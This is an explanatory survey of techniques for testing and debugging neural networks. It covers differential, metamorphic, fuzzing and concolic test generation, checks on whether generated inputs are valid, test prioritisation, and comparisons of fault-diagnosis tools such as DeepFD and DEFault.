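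A disagreement also doesn't show which model is wrong. Pei and colleagues treat the majority's answer as correct, which fails if most of the models make the same mistake. If they all make it, there is no disagreement. Pei and colleagues consider this unlikely because developers mostly build and train their models independently, but independent teams often train on the same public data. If three networks all learn from the castle and palace pictures whose labels depended on the sky, all three will classify a castle under a clear sky as a palace, and differential testing will miss the error.

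A metamorphic relation is a rule that says how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a known way. *DeepRoad* (2018), which tests self-driving systems, gives the general form. If p is the program, f a change to the input and g the matching change to the output, then for every input i

p(f(i)) = g(p(i))

A tester can check a sine program on any number without knowing the sine of that number, because sin(−i) should equal −sin(i). Similarly, adding rain to a photograph of the road should not change the steering angle that a model predicts. *DeepTest* (2017) used relations of this kind to find erroneous behaviour in self-driving models without a detailed specification.

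A metamorphic relation can expose the castle fault, even with a single model. The tester replaces the clear sky in a picture with clouds, and the answer changes from "palace" to "castle" although the building is the same. But the method misses consistent errors. If a model classifies a 7 as a 1 both before and after a small rotation, the relation holds and the test passes.

The relation can also be wrong. A 6 turned upside down is a 9, so the tester has to limit the rotation. With steering angles, the tester has to decide how large a difference to tolerate, because 14 and 15 degrees may both be acceptable on the same bend. A filter that imitates rain by drawing streaks across a photograph leaves out the reflections on a wet road, so passing a test with artificial rain is weak evidence that the network can handle real rain.

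### Following the gradient to a disagreement

An oracle is only useful with inputs that might fail. DeepXplore, the generator by Pei and colleagues, looks for them by differential testing. Training uses the gradient to work out how to change the weights for a fixed set of images. DeepXplore keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient to work out how to change the image:

1. Take an unlabelled image x that all the models put in the same class c, and pick one model j at random.
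2. Pick a neuron n that no test has activated so far, and calculate the score below.
3. Calculate how the score changes with each pixel, and restrict the changes to plausible ones.
4. Move the pixels a small step in the direction that raises the score.
5. Keep the image if model j now disagrees with the others. Otherwise go back to step 2.

The score is

Σₖ≠ⱼ Fₖ(x)[c] − λ₁ · Fⱼ(x)[c] + λ₂ · fₙ(x)

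where Fₖ(x)[c] is the probability that model k gives to class c, and fₙ(x) is the output of neuron n. The first two terms reward an image for which the other models still answer c and model j does not. The last term rewards neuron coverage, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the balance. Suppose three models each give "car" a probability of 0.9. With λ₁ = 1, and leaving out the neuron, the score is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If the altered image gets 0.85 and 0.8 from two of the models but only 0.3 from model j, the score rises to 1.35.

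The restrictions in step 3 depend on the kind of input. For photographs, Pei and colleagues allowed DeepXplore only to lighten or darken the whole picture, cover one rectangle, or add small black patches that resemble dirt on the lens. To keep Android apps working, they allowed it only to add entries to the manifest, a file that lists an app's components and permissions.

From 2,000 starting images, DeepXplore found between 827 and 1,968 disagreements for each digit classifier and at least 1,969 for each ImageNet classifier. Finding each disagreement took about a second on a laptop. In one case, a steering model correctly turned left in a photograph of a bend, but turned right into the guardrail when the photograph was slightly darker.

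Pei and colleagues also used disagreements to find bad training data. They trained one digit classifier on clean data and another on data in which 30 per cent of the nines were mislabelled as 1. Then they generated images that the clean model read as 9 and the other read as 1, and looked up the most similar training images. This identified 95.6 per cent of the mislabelled nines. The method relied on a clean model, which a developer with bad data usually lacks.

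### Fuzzing

Fuzzing means running a program on large numbers of randomly altered inputs. Coverage-guided fuzzing keeps any altered input that makes the program do something new, and alters it again later. Small changes can thus add up to inputs that no single random change would produce. Odena and Goodfellow (2018), in *TensorFuzz*, brought the method to neural networks. Their tool starts with a collection of valid inputs and repeats four steps:

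1. Choose an input from the collection, with a preference for recent additions.
2. Alter it, by adding noise to an image or by inserting, deleting or replacing a character in a text.
3. Run the network. If the result meets the tester's definition of a failure, save the input as a failing test.
4. If the network's activations are new, add the input to the collection.

Odena and Goodfellow found neuron coverage too easy to satisfy, so their tool counts a set of activations as new if it is further than a distance L from every set stored earlier. Suppose the tool tracks two neurons, has stored the activations (1, 0) and (0, 2), and uses L = 0.5. It discards an input with activations (1.2, 0.1), which are only 0.22 from the nearest stored pair, but keeps one with activations (1, 1), which are at a distance of 1. For real networks, tracking only the last layer or the one before it often worked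 well.

Some failures can be detected without a label. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with a deliberately careless loss calculation that could produce NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined operation such as zero divided by zero). The classifier reached 98 per cent accuracy, and no image in MNIST triggered the error. TensorFuzz quickly found inputs that did. It also searched for inputs on which a network and a compressed copy that uses less precise numbers disagree, a form of differential testing in which the copy is the second model. According to *On Testing Machine Learning Programs* (2018), TensorFuzz did better than random search at both tasks.

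*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2018) applies the same loop to wrong classifications. Its oracle is the metamorphic relation that an altered image should keep its label. Four of its eight kinds of change alter pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise), and four move the pixels (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation). A long series of changes can make a digit unrecognisable even if each is harmless alone, so DeepHunter moves the pixels of an image at most once and limits the total change in pixel values. If fewer than a share α of the pixels have changed, they may change by any amount. Otherwise no pixel may change by as much as β · 255, where 255 is the full range from black to white. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.2, for example, up to 78 of the 784 pixels in a digit image could change by any amount, or any number of pixels could change by up to 50 levels.

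Later fuzzers mostly refine how the search chooses inputs and the changes to make to them. The fuzzer in *Many-Objective Search-Based Coverage-Guided Automatic Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2024) optimised three coverage criteria at once and raised coverage by about 12 per cent on a large image classifier and about 40 per cent on small digit classifiers. But coverage is only weakly related to faults, so those gains are poor evidence of how many more faults the fuzzer would find. New fuzzers were still appearing in 2026, including the one in *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks*.

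### Solving for an input

Random changes to an input may never activate a particular neuron, so concolic testing calculates an input that will activate it. The name combines "concrete" and "symbolic". *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the method for networks with a tool called DeepConcolic. According to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018), the tool first runs the network on concrete inputs, then ranks the coverage goals those inputs have not met. For a promising goal, it treats the pixels as unknowns and solves for values that meet the goal.

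Suppose a neuron's weighted sum is 2a − b − 1, where a and b are two pixels between 0 and 1. For a = 0.4 and b = 0.3 the sum is −0.5, so ReLU outputs zero and the neuron stays inactive. The solver searches for the smallest change to the pixels that makes the sum positive. Raising a by 0.17 and lowering b by 0.17 gives 2 · 0.57 − 0.13 − 1 = 0.01, so the neuron activates.

Deeper in the network, the formula depends on which earlier neurons are active, and just 30 ReLU neurons have over a billion possible activation patterns. The concrete run supplies one of these patterns, and if the solver holds it fixed, the rest of the calculation is linear and much easier. DeepConcolic reached high coverage and found many adversarial examples, but it can be slow. In one later comparison, researchers gave it 12 hours to generate tests from a single starting image.

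### Searching with a generative model

All these tools start from an existing image and mostly stay close to it. A generative model, a network trained to produce new examples resembling its training data, allows a wider search. A common type is the variational autoencoder (VAE). Its encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers called a latent vector, and its decoder turns a latent vector back into an image. A tester can change the latent vector and decode the result. The change may make a digit wider, more slanted or rounder, whereas most random changes to pixels just add noise.

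*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compares two tools of this kind. Sinvad adds a random number to one entry of the latent vector and favours changes that bring the classifier closer to an error or produce surprising activations. Feature Perturbations changes the outputs of the generative model's early layers, which represent broad features of the picture.

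DeepJanus gets a similar effect without a generative model. It describes a handwritten digit as a set of curves, moves the points that control the curves, and redraws the digit. This method requires a good way to describe the input using parts like these, and Riccio and Tonella found no effective one for complex photographs.

### Are the generated inputs still valid?

The main objection to all these generators is that many of their images may no longer be meaningful. A square root function can reject a negative number, but a network accepts any array of the right size. An animal classifier will name an animal even if the photograph shows a car. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the task's labels. If nobody can tell what an image shows, the classifier's label for it is not evidence of a fault.

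In *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021) checked validity automatically. A VAE reconstructs images like those in its training data better than unfamiliar ones, so they used reconstruction quality as a validity score. For digits, they set the pass mark at the score that best separated digits from pictures of clothing. They then checked the images generated by DeepXplore, DeepConcolic and DLFuzz, a fuzzer that adds faint noise to an image and needs only one model.

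On average, 42 per cent of the generated tests were invalid by this measure, including every test from DeepConcolic. The share depended on the kind of change. For digits, over 90 per cent of DeepXplore's images with a covered rectangle were invalid, compared with less than 1 per cent of those with scattered patches. Invalid tests also inflate coverage. In one digit classifier, 100 valid tests from DeepXplore covered 69.2 per cent of the neurons, and adding 100 invalid ones raised this to 80.8 per cent.

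Riccio and Tonella checked such results against human judgement. They used five generators to make images that a classifier got wrong, always starting from a 5 for handwritten digits and photographed house numbers, and from a pizza for ImageNet. A total of 220 people took part, and two of them judged each image. Riccio and Tonella left out images on which the two disagreed about validity, and then counted how many of the valid images still showed the original object. The results for digits and house numbers, in per cent, were:

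| Generator | Digits valid (Dola's check) | Digits valid (people) | Valid digits still a 5 | House numbers valid (people) | Valid house numbers still a 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 35 | 81 | 92 | 77 | 79 |
| DLFuzz | 37 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 50 |
| Sinvad | 97 | 100 | 58 | 90 | 9 |
| Feature Perturbations | 90 | 99 | 54 | 81 | 46 |
| DeepJanus | 97 | 100 | 93 | 61 | 9 |

The digit columns suggest that Dola and colleagues overestimated the number of invalid tests, at least for DeepXplore and DLFuzz. MNIST digits have a completely black background, so the automatic check rejects a digit with faint grey noise behind it, although people can read it easily. Over all tasks and generators, automatic checks accepted 84 per cent of the images and agreed with people 78 per cent of the time. The checks can also be too lenient. On ImageNet they accepted every image, but people rejected 40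 per cent of those from Sinvad. That percentage covers only ten images, because the two judges disagreed about the other ten.

Changed labels are a more serious problem. On average, only 38 per cent of the valid house numbers that the generators presented as failures still showed a 5. Sinvad often turned the 5 into a clear picture of another digit, such as a 1. If the classifier then labelled it "1", the oracle wrongly counted that correct answer as a failure.

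This problem is worse for more accurate models. Suppose a generator alters 1,000 pictures of a 5 and accidentally turns 50 of them into other digits. A classifier that misreads 1 per cent of images will label nearly all of those 50 as something other than 5, and will also misread about 10 of the remaining 950. Only about 10 of the 60 apparent failures are real. With a classifier that misreads 10 per cent, about 95 of roughly 140 are real. Riccio and Tonella similarly found in earlier work that apparent failures of a good model were more likely to be invalid than those of a poor one.

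Dola and colleagues added the validity score to DeepXplore's objective, so that the search moves towards images that the VAE scores as similar to its training data. The modified tool also discards any image that scores below the validity threshold. It produced 5.6 times as many valid digits as DeepXplore alone, and 1.6 times as many valid house numbers. The average time per valid test fell from 4.7 to 1.7 minutes. But the same VAE was used to guide the search and to decide which results counted as valid, so the improvement might be smaller if people judged validity.

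Riccio and Tonella suggest several other remedies. A generator can limit the total distance from the starting image, because limits on single changes still let the changes accumulate. A search with a generative model can stay within the range of internal values seen in training, as Feature Perturbations does but Sinvad doesn't. Testers can also produce new images with a generative model, filter out the invalid ones, and then make only faint changes to the rest. None of these remedies guarantees that the label stays the same, so testers should still check a sample of the apparent failures by eye before counting them.

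### Which inputs should people label first?

A team that already has a large collection of real inputs may not need a generator. It needs to find the failures among, say, 100,000 unlabelled images when it can label only 1,000. Test selection ranks the images so that likely failures come first.

*DeepGini* (2019) ranks them by how uncertain the classifier is. The last layer of a classifier, called the softmax layer, gives each class a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. If p₁ to p_C are the probabilities of the C classes, the score is

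DeepGini = 1 − (p₁² + p₂² + … + p_C²)

An image's score is the chance that two labels drawn at random from the model's own probabilities for that image will differ. If the model gives one image probabilities of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05 across three classes, the score is 1 − (0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025) = 0.185. If it gives a second image 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, the score is 1 − (0.16 + 0.1225 + 0.0625) = 0.655, close to the maximum of 0.667 for three classes. The team labels the second image first because its score is higher.

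DeepGini finds inputs that a model is unsure about, so it misses errors the model makes confidently. If the classifier gives a barred seven a probability of 0.98 of being a 4, and 0.01 for each of two other classes, the score is about 0.04. The image goes near the bottom of the list, and the team probably never labels it. A network can make this kind of error when it has learned to rely on a misleading pattern in the training data.

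Simpler scores work just as well. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, compared DeepGini with 38 other ways of ranking inputs on three image tasks and one task of judging whether film reviews are positive. They repeated the experiments with 100 separately trained models and also tested each method on corrupted data, such as blurred images and texts with typing errors.

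Their measure is the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), which counts each wrong answer as a separate fault. If m failures stand at positions r₁ to r_m in a list of n inputs, then

APFD = 1 − (r₁ + … + r_m) / (n · m) + 1 / (2n)

With ten inputs and failures in positions 1 and 3, this is 1 − 4/20 + 1/20 = 0.85, or 85 per cent. With failures in positions 9 and 10 it is 10 per cent, and a random order gives about 50 per cent. Some of their results, in per cent, were:

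| Ranking by | Digits | Corrupted digits | Colour photographs | Film reviews | Time for digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepGini | 98.2 | 87.8 | 70.9 | 73.5 | 1 s |
| 1 minus the highest probability | 98.2 | 88.1 | 70.8 | 73.5 | 1 s |
| Repeated predictions with random neurons switched off | 97.4 | 90.6 | – | 60.4 | 221 s |
| Surprise (distance from training data) | 92.5 | 69.7 | 61.2 | 66.2 | 1,060 s |
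| Boundary coverage | 56.9 | 53.3 | 49.6 | 60.1 | 53 s |
| Neuron coverage | 43.8 | 48.7 | 48.9 | 26.6 | 17 s |

Neuron coverage did worse than a random order on all four tasks. Weiss and Tonella found no significant difference between DeepGini and a simpler score, 1 minus the highest probability. The two must give identical results for film reviews because there are only two classes. With probabilities p and 1 − p, the DeepGini score equals 2p(1 − p), which puts the inputs in the same order as the simpler score.

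Earlier results overstated DeepGini's effectiveness. The original study added adversarial examples to its digit images and reported a figure above 98 per cent. Many attacks stop as soon as the model picks the wrong class, when its confidence is still low, so DeepGini finds these examples easily. The figure was more than ten percentage points lower with corrupted images, which are closer to the inputs a deployed model receives. An attacker who continues until the model has high confidence in the wrong class can hide an example from any score based on the model's output probabilities.

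Good selection helps less with retraining. When Weiss and Tonella added randomly chosen images to the training data, accuracy on corrupted digits rose from 93.68 to 95.52 per cent. Choosing the images with DeepGini instead raised accuracy by another 0.89 percentage points. On uncorrupted data, the advantage over random choice was at most 0.17 points.

APFD does not penalize repetition, so a ranking gets full credit for finding 40 barred sevens in a row. A team can reduce repetition by choosing a varied subset of the most uncertain inputs, and coverage may help with that choice. Some teams then use the selected tests as starting inputs for a generator, which Guo and colleagues call common in recent work.

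DeepGini also applies only to classifiers. A language model that writes free text gives probabilities for each token rather than for a fixed list of answers. It can phrase the same correct answer in many ways, so uncertainty about the next token doesn't always mean the answer is likely to be wrong.

### Estimating accuracy is a different task

Tests chosen to find failures are a misleading measure of how often a model fails. Suppose a model is right on 95 per cent of 10,000 inputs. A team labels the 200 inputs the model is least certain about and finds 120 errors. This is a good result for debugging, but treating those 200 inputs as typical would put the model's accuracy at 40 per cent.

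In *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2019) study how to estimate a model's accuracy in actual use with few labels. Their example is a hospital that wants to use a model from abroad to judge whether scans show malignant tumours. The hospital has to check the model on its own patients and equipment, but confirming the right answer for one scan may take a biopsy.

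The simplest method is to label a random sample and calculate the share of correct answers. If the true accuracy is a and the sample has n inputs, the standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is √(a(1 − a)/n). For a = 0.95 and n = 200, it is about 1.5 percentage points, and halving it takes 800 labels in total.

Dividing the inputs into groups can reduce the error in the estimated accuracy. If group j makes up a share Pⱼ of all inputs, and the model is right on a share aⱼ of the labelled inputs in that group, the estimate is Σⱼ Pⱼ · aⱼ. Suppose the model is confident about 80 per cent of the scans and unsure about the rest. The hospital labels 50 confident cases and 150 unsure ones, and finds that the model is right on 98 per cent of the confident cases and 80 per cent of the unsure ones. The estimate is 0.8 · 0.98 + 0.2 · 0.8 = 0.944. The hospital can label more of the unsure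 cases, where results vary most, because the shares Pⱼ correct for the imbalance.

This works if confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Li and colleagues found that the method performed very well when the model suited the new data, but much worse when it didn't. This is a problem because the hospital mainly wants to check for a poor fit.

Their alternative uses the last hidden layer, the one just before the output. They divide each neuron's output range into sections and choose a sample whose outputs fall into those sections in nearly the same proportions as those of the whole collection. They argue that this layer stays informative on new data even when the model's confidence does not, noting that developers often adapt a network to a new task by retraining only what comes after it. In their experiments with image classifiers, this method needed about half as many labels as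 random sampling for the same precision. With similar results, the hospital would need about half as many biopsies.

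## When a supervised model fails, how is the cause located?

A list of misclassified images doesn't show a developer what to change, because different mistakes can produce the same low accuracy. If a digit classifier gets only 10 per cent of its images right, which is no better than guessing, the learning rate may be so high that every adjustment overshoots. The programmer may also have forgotten the activation functions, or someone may have shuffled the labels so that they no longer match the images.

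In ordinary code, a programmer can trace a wrong value back through the statements that produced it. In a neural network, nearly every weight contributes to a wrong answer, and the code that multiplies the weights is usually correct. A fault in the program would have affected the weights earlier, during training. Most tools, including *DeepFD* (Cao, Wen and colleagues, 2022), therefore monitor the training run instead of analysing individual errors.

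Researchers use three terms for the results of these tools. Detection means noticing that something is wrong, diagnosis means naming the kind of cause (the loss function, say), and localisation means pointing to a layer or a line of code. Much of the disagreement between published results comes from confusing these terms.

### Rules for spotting a bad training run

Each training step has a forward pass, which computes the outputs and the loss, and a backward pass, which computes the gradients and changes the weights. Wardat, Le and Rajan (2021), in *DeepLocalize*, inspect both by attaching a small function to the training program, which runs after every batch:

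1. In the forward pass, it averages each layer's outputs. It raises an alarm if the average is infinite or NaN, is zero too often, or hasn't changed for 50 iterations.
2. It checks whether the loss and accuracy are valid numbers, and whether they have stopped improving.
3. In the backward pass, it checks the weights and their changes, from the last layer to the first.
4. At the first alarm it stops training and reports the layer, the pass and the iteration.

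This shows where the numbers went wrong, but not why. Wardat, Dantas Cruz and colleagues (2022), in *DeepDiagnosis*, added a way to get from symptoms to remedies. Their tool looks for eight symptoms, including these:

- Dead neurons: more than 70 per cent of a layer's ReLU neurons output zero.
- Saturation: more than half the neurons in a layer receive sums beyond −5 or 5, where the sigmoid and tanh activation functions are almost flat.
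- Vanishing gradient: the average size of a layer's gradients is below 0.0000001, so its weights hardly move.
- Loss not decreasing: the loss is no lower than its average over the previous five steps.

Every symptom has several possible causes. A vanishing gradient, for example, can come from too many layers, a low learning rate, an unsuitable activation function or badly chosen starting weights. DeepDiagnosis narrows these down by checking, among other things, whether the training data lie between −1 and 1 and whether the gradients are about a thousandth the size of the weights. It then uses a decision tree of 24 rules to choose one of seven recommendations. If several causes remain possible, the tool tries the most common one first, which is sensible but less helpful to a developer whose program has an unusual fault.

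AutoTrainer detects training problems and tries to fix them automatically, according to *An Empirical Study of Fault Localisation Techniques for Deep Learning* (Humbatova, Kim and colleagues, 2024). It trains a poorly performing model further and checks for five problems, such as an oscillating loss. It then applies possible fixes in a set order, training for one more epoch (a pass through the training data) after each fix to check whether the symptom has gone.

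UMLAUT uses ten rules of thumb from textbooks, courses and blogs. Some of the rules apply to the data or the code. For example, it warns when accuracy on held-back data exceeds 95 per cent after the third epoch. Such high accuracy so early may mean that the held-back data overlap with the training data.

Tools that diagnose faults with fixed rules can give a lot of wrong advice. In tests by Humbatova and colleagues, UMLAUT recommended a softmax function for the last layer of 20 out of 22 faulty programs, but in 73 per cent of those cases the layer already had one. DeepDiagnosis gave the same advice for 15 programs, and two-thirds of them didn't need it.

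### From a wrong loss function to a diagnosis

One program that researchers have used to test these tools comes from a Stack Overflow question about a digit classifier that learned nothing. The classifier had two layers, of 30 and 10 neurons, without activation functions. Its loss function was the mean squared error, the average squared difference between the outputs and the labels, and its learning rate was 3. Its accuracy was 10 per cent and its loss was NaN (not a number).

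A model with a single weight w shows how this can happen. If the input is 1 and the correct output is 1, the squared error is (w − 1)² and its gradient is 2(w − 1). A training step with a learning rate of 3 gives

new w = w − 3 · 2(w − 1)

so the difference between w and the right value is multiplied by −5. Starting from 2, w goes to −4, then 26, then −124. After 28 steps the squared error is too large for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, and the computer records it as infinite. Further calculations with infinite values soon produce NaN.

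The usual loss for a classifier is cross-entropy, −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct class. With a softmax layer, the gradient at each output is the predicted probability minus the label (0 or 1), so it stays between −1 and 1. Wardat and colleagues derived a fix from the answers on Stack Overflow, which switched the loss to cross-entropy and added the missing activation functions. Accuracy rose to 96 per cent with the learning rate still at 3.

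DeepLocalize stopped the faulty program after about two seconds and reported an error in the backward pass of the second layer. This is a good clue for a developer who knows that the gradient of the loss enters the network there, but the message doesn't mention the loss function. In experiments by Cao and colleagues on the same program, AutoTrainer reported an exploding gradient and UMLAUT reported a missing softmax layer. Their own tool, DeepFD, reported the activation functions and the loss function as the faults.

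When Humbatova and colleagues tested four tools on a program from the same post, none identified the loss function as a fault. UMLAUT came closest, identifying the activation functions and the learning rate. DeepDiagnosis identified the activation function of one layer. NeuraLint, which checks the code, also identified one of the activation functions but wrongly reported the starting values of the biases (constants added to each neuron's sum) as a fault. This time DeepFD reported the optimiser (the formula that turns gradients into weight changes), which wasn't on the list of known faults.

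That list included the learning rate, even though the earlier fix had not changed it. The one-weight model shows why both views are defensible. With a learning rate of 0.1 and the same loss, each step multiplies the difference by 0.8 and w settles at the right value. When a program has several adequate repairs, it has no single correct diagnosis.

### Learning from deliberately broken programs

Cao and colleagues object to rules with fixed thresholds because nobody knows how much a loss must oscillate before the learning rate becomes suspect. DeepFD learns this from examples:

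1. Take working programs (233 in their case) and plant up to five kinds of fault in copies of them: a wrong loss function, optimiser or activation function, too few epochs, or an extreme learning rate.
2. Train the originals and the copies repeatedly. Count a copy as faulty only if its accuracy is lower by more than chance would explain.
3. Record 20 quantities during training, such as the loss and the number of times it rises. Summarise each with eight statistics, such as the mean and the variance, which gives 160 features.
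4. Train three standard classifiers to predict the planted faults from these features.

For a new program, DeepFD reports every fault that any of the three classifiers predicts, then searches the code for the lines that set the suspect options. Combining the predictions this way catches more faults but also produces more false alarms. One test program was stuck at 50 per cent accuracy on the XOR problem, which is to decide whether exactly one of two inputs is 1. The program had the wrong loss function, a poor learning rate and too few epochs. DeepFD reported all three faults, but it also reported the activation functions, for a total of four of the five fault types it can detect.

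DeepFD correctly diagnosed 27 of 52 real faulty programs, and UMLAUT correctly diagnosed 14. DeepFD pointed to a faulty line in 42 per cent of the programs, against 23 per cent for UMLAUT. Cao and colleagues counted a diagnosis as correct if it included at least one of the program's faults, which favours a tool that lists many possible faults. More than half of the programs in their collection had several faults.

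DeepFD has at least two successors. *An Effective Data-Driven Approach for Localizing Deep Learning Faults* (Wardat, Le and Dantas Cruz, 2023) presents Deep4Deep, which gives a neural network the measurements from 40 epochs in sequence and a description of the program's layers. When tested on a digit classifier with the wrong loss function and the wrong optimiser, Deep4Deep found both faults but took 49 minutes. DeepDiagnosis took 38 seconds but found only the wrong loss function.

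*Improved Detection and Diagnosis of Faults in Deep Neural Networks* (Jahan, Shah and colleagues, 2025) describes the other successor, DEFault. The researchers planted faults in 60 repaired programs from Stack Overflow to make 14,652 variants. One classifier decides whether a program is faulty, and seven others then check for one category of fault each. Two of these categories, regularisation (measures against memorising the training data) and starting weights, are not covered by DeepFD. DEFault identified the right category in 92 per cent of tests with planted faults, but in only 63 per cent of the 52 real programs. DeepFD scored 76 per cent on the planted faults and 52 per cent on the real programs.

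Neither DeepFD nor DEFault was trained on programs with bad training data; Jahan and colleagues deliberately left such faults out. So neither tool directly helps a developer whose training labels are shuffled, although nearly all the developers surveyed for the taxonomy of real faults had run into problems with training data.

### Checking the code without training

NeuraLint needs no training run. It converts the program into a graph of layers and settings and checks the graph against 23 rules. One rule checks that the output of each layer fits the input of the next. Another flags layers whose weights all start at the same value, which is a mistake because the neurons then receive identical updates and never learn to do different things.

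Static checks are quick, but they can miss faults that depend on how training unfolds. Jahan and colleagues tried to distinguish faulty programs from correct ones using only simple properties of the code, such as the number of layers and neurons. Their classifier was right 62.5 per cent of the time, slightly worse than labelling every program faulty, which would have been right 62.7 per cent of the time. Measurements from training raised the accuracy to 97 per cent. The code properties did help afterwards to identify which aspect of a layer was wrong.

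### Suspicious neurons

DeepFault, which Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen presented in 2019, looks for the cause in the trained network. It adapts a method for ordinary code, in which a statement is suspicious if failing tests run it more often than passing tests do. DeepFault treats neurons like statements. One of the standard formulas for this, called Ochiai, is

suspiciousness(n) = a_f / √((a_f + i_f) · (a_f + a_p))

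where a_f is the number of misclassified inputs that activate neuron n, i_f is the number of misclassified inputs that leave it inactive, and a_p is the number of correctly classified inputs that activate it. Suppose a model gets 100 inputs wrong and 900 right. A neuron that is active on 80 of the errors and 120 of the correct answers scores 80/√(100 · 200) = 0.57. One that is active on 80 errors and 720 correct answers scores only 0.28, because it is active on most inputs anyway. DeepFault then generates inputs based on the suspicious neurons, for use in retraining.

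Cao and colleagues object that a developer can't do much with the name of a neuron, and that adjusting neurons may hide a fault in the program that will return the next time someone trains the model. This is a good argument when the program is at fault, but a weaker one when the program is fine and the model has learned a misleading pattern. In the classifier that learned to tell castles from palaces by the sky, a high score for a neuron that responds to clear skies would be a useful hint.

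### How often are the tools right?

Wardat, Le and Dantas Cruz compared six tools on 44 faulty programs from Stack Overflow and GitHub:

| Tool | Flagged as faulty | Correctly diagnosed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepDiagnosis | 39 | 26 |
| Deep4Deep | 44 | 24 |
| DeepFD | 41 | 23 |
| UMLAUT | 43 | 13 |
| DeepLocalize | 34 | 7 |
| AutoTrainer | 8 | 7 |

The paper's own table gives slightly higher figures for three of the tools, including 42 and 24 for DeepFD. The middle column means little, because every program was faulty, so a tool that always raised an alarm would score 44. The last column is more useful, but the same research group built DeepDiagnosis, Deep4Deep and DeepLocalize, and it copied DeepFD's results from the DeepFD paper instead of rerunning the tool.

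DeepLocalize's result of 7 out of 44 is also much lower than in its original evaluation, where it located 21 of 40 faults. This is probably because the original evaluation counted finding the right layer or setting as a success, while the later one required a specific cause, such as the optimiser.

Humbatova and colleagues independently compared fault-localisation tools on 22 faults. They planted 13 of these in working programs. The other nine were real faults, the only ones in DeepFD's collection of 58 that had proved reliably reproducible. To allow for the randomness of training, they ran DeepDiagnosis and UMLAUT 20 times on each program and gave DeepFD measurements from 20 training runs. The tools' answers were stable.

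They measured recall, the share of a program's known faults that a tool names, and precision, the share of the named faults that are correct. Because a fault can have more than one repair, they also searched for alternatives to each known fix. Starting from each faulty program, they changed one setting at a time, trained each variant ten times and kept those that did at least as well as the known fix. With up to 48 hours of searching per fault, they found an average of 69 alternative fixes for the planted faults and 28 for the real ones, but none for four faults.

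| Tool | Recall, known fix only | Recall, with alternatives | Precision, known fix only | Precision, with alternatives | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFD | 0.31 | 0.61 | 0.19 | 0.41 | 278 s |
| NeuraLint | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 9 s |
| UMLAUT | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 41 s |
| DeepDiagnosis | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 14 s |

Another of the paper's tables puts DeepFD's precision with alternatives at 0.37. By either figure, more than half of what it reports is wrong.

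The higher recall with alternatives is partly a result of lenient scoring. Humbatova and colleagues compared each answer with all the available fixes and kept the best match. DeepFD often lists three or four settings, so with dozens of fixes available it has a good chance of matching some of them. DeepFD also doesn't identify which layer has the wrong activation function. If its two correct answers about activation functions are excluded, its recall for the known fixes falls from 0.31 to 0.21, the same as UMLAUT's.

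DeepFD's lead over NeuraLint was not statistically significant (p = 0.066), and NeuraLint is about 30 times faster, so it makes sense to run NeuraLint, the static checker, first. DeepDiagnosis ranked first in its creators' comparison but last in the independent one. One comparison used only 44 programs and the other only 22, so the ranking of these tools is still very uncertain.

### Programs that the tool has never seen

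DEFault's 92 per cent comes from a random split of the 14,652 variants, so variants of the same original program could appear in both the training and test data. But developers will usually want to use the tool on programs that were not in its training data.

*Evaluation-Strategy Gap in Fault Diagnosis of Deep Learning Programs* measures how much this matters. Its author, Sigma Jahan, also led the work on DEFault, so she was testing her own tool among others. She used the 4,980 of her 5,542 training records that contained at least one complete epoch, and trained a simple classifier to distinguish four types of fault using the first five epochs. She split the records at random in one test and kept each program's records together in the other, so that no program appeared in both the training and test data.

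Balanced accuracy, which gives each type of fault equal weight, was 0.469 on the random split and 0.279 on unseen programs. The 95 per cent confidence interval for unseen programs, 0.232 to 0.319, includes 0.25, the score expected from guessing. The drop was larger with random forests, the more flexible kind of classifier that DEFault uses. With either DEFault's or DeepFD's features, they scored above 0.65 on the random split and 0.32 on unseen programs.

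The reason is that the measurements reveal which program is running. From the same five epochs, a classifier identified the right program out of 38 in 62 per cent of cases, compared with under 3 per cent for guessing. Jahan then shuffled the fault labels among the runs of each program, which made them useless for learning what a fault looks like. With the random split, a classifier for six types of fault still scored 0.41 on the shuffled labels, against 0.47 on the true ones. It could do this by recognising the program and guessing a fault that was common in it.

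She also rescaled the measurements within each program, which removed most of the differences between programs. The score with the random split fell from 0.468 to 0.325, while the score on unseen programs fell only from 0.178 to 0.158.

Extra measurements can make this worse. One task was to detect runs in which accuracy on the training data and on held-back data differed by at least ten percentage points. Jahan scored the classifier by the chance that it ranks a run with such a gap above one without, so guessing gives 0.5. Adding measurements of gradients, activations, the learning rate and computer resources raised the score from 0.874 to 0.897 on familiar programs but lowered it from 0.858 to 0.612 on unseen ones. In DEFault's evaluation, graphics memory use had been among the most informative features. Memory use depends heavily on the size of the network, so it may mostly have helped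 the classifier identify the program.

Some signals do carry over to unseen programs. Of the 219 runs in which the loss exceeded a million, 211 did so in the first epoch. A classifier using ordinary measurements from that epoch scored 0.918 at detecting such runs on unseen programs. Adding a measure of curvature, which is how fast the gradient changes as the weights move, raised the score to 0.977. A tool can therefore alert a developer early that a new program's training is diverging, even if it identifies the cause not much better than chance.

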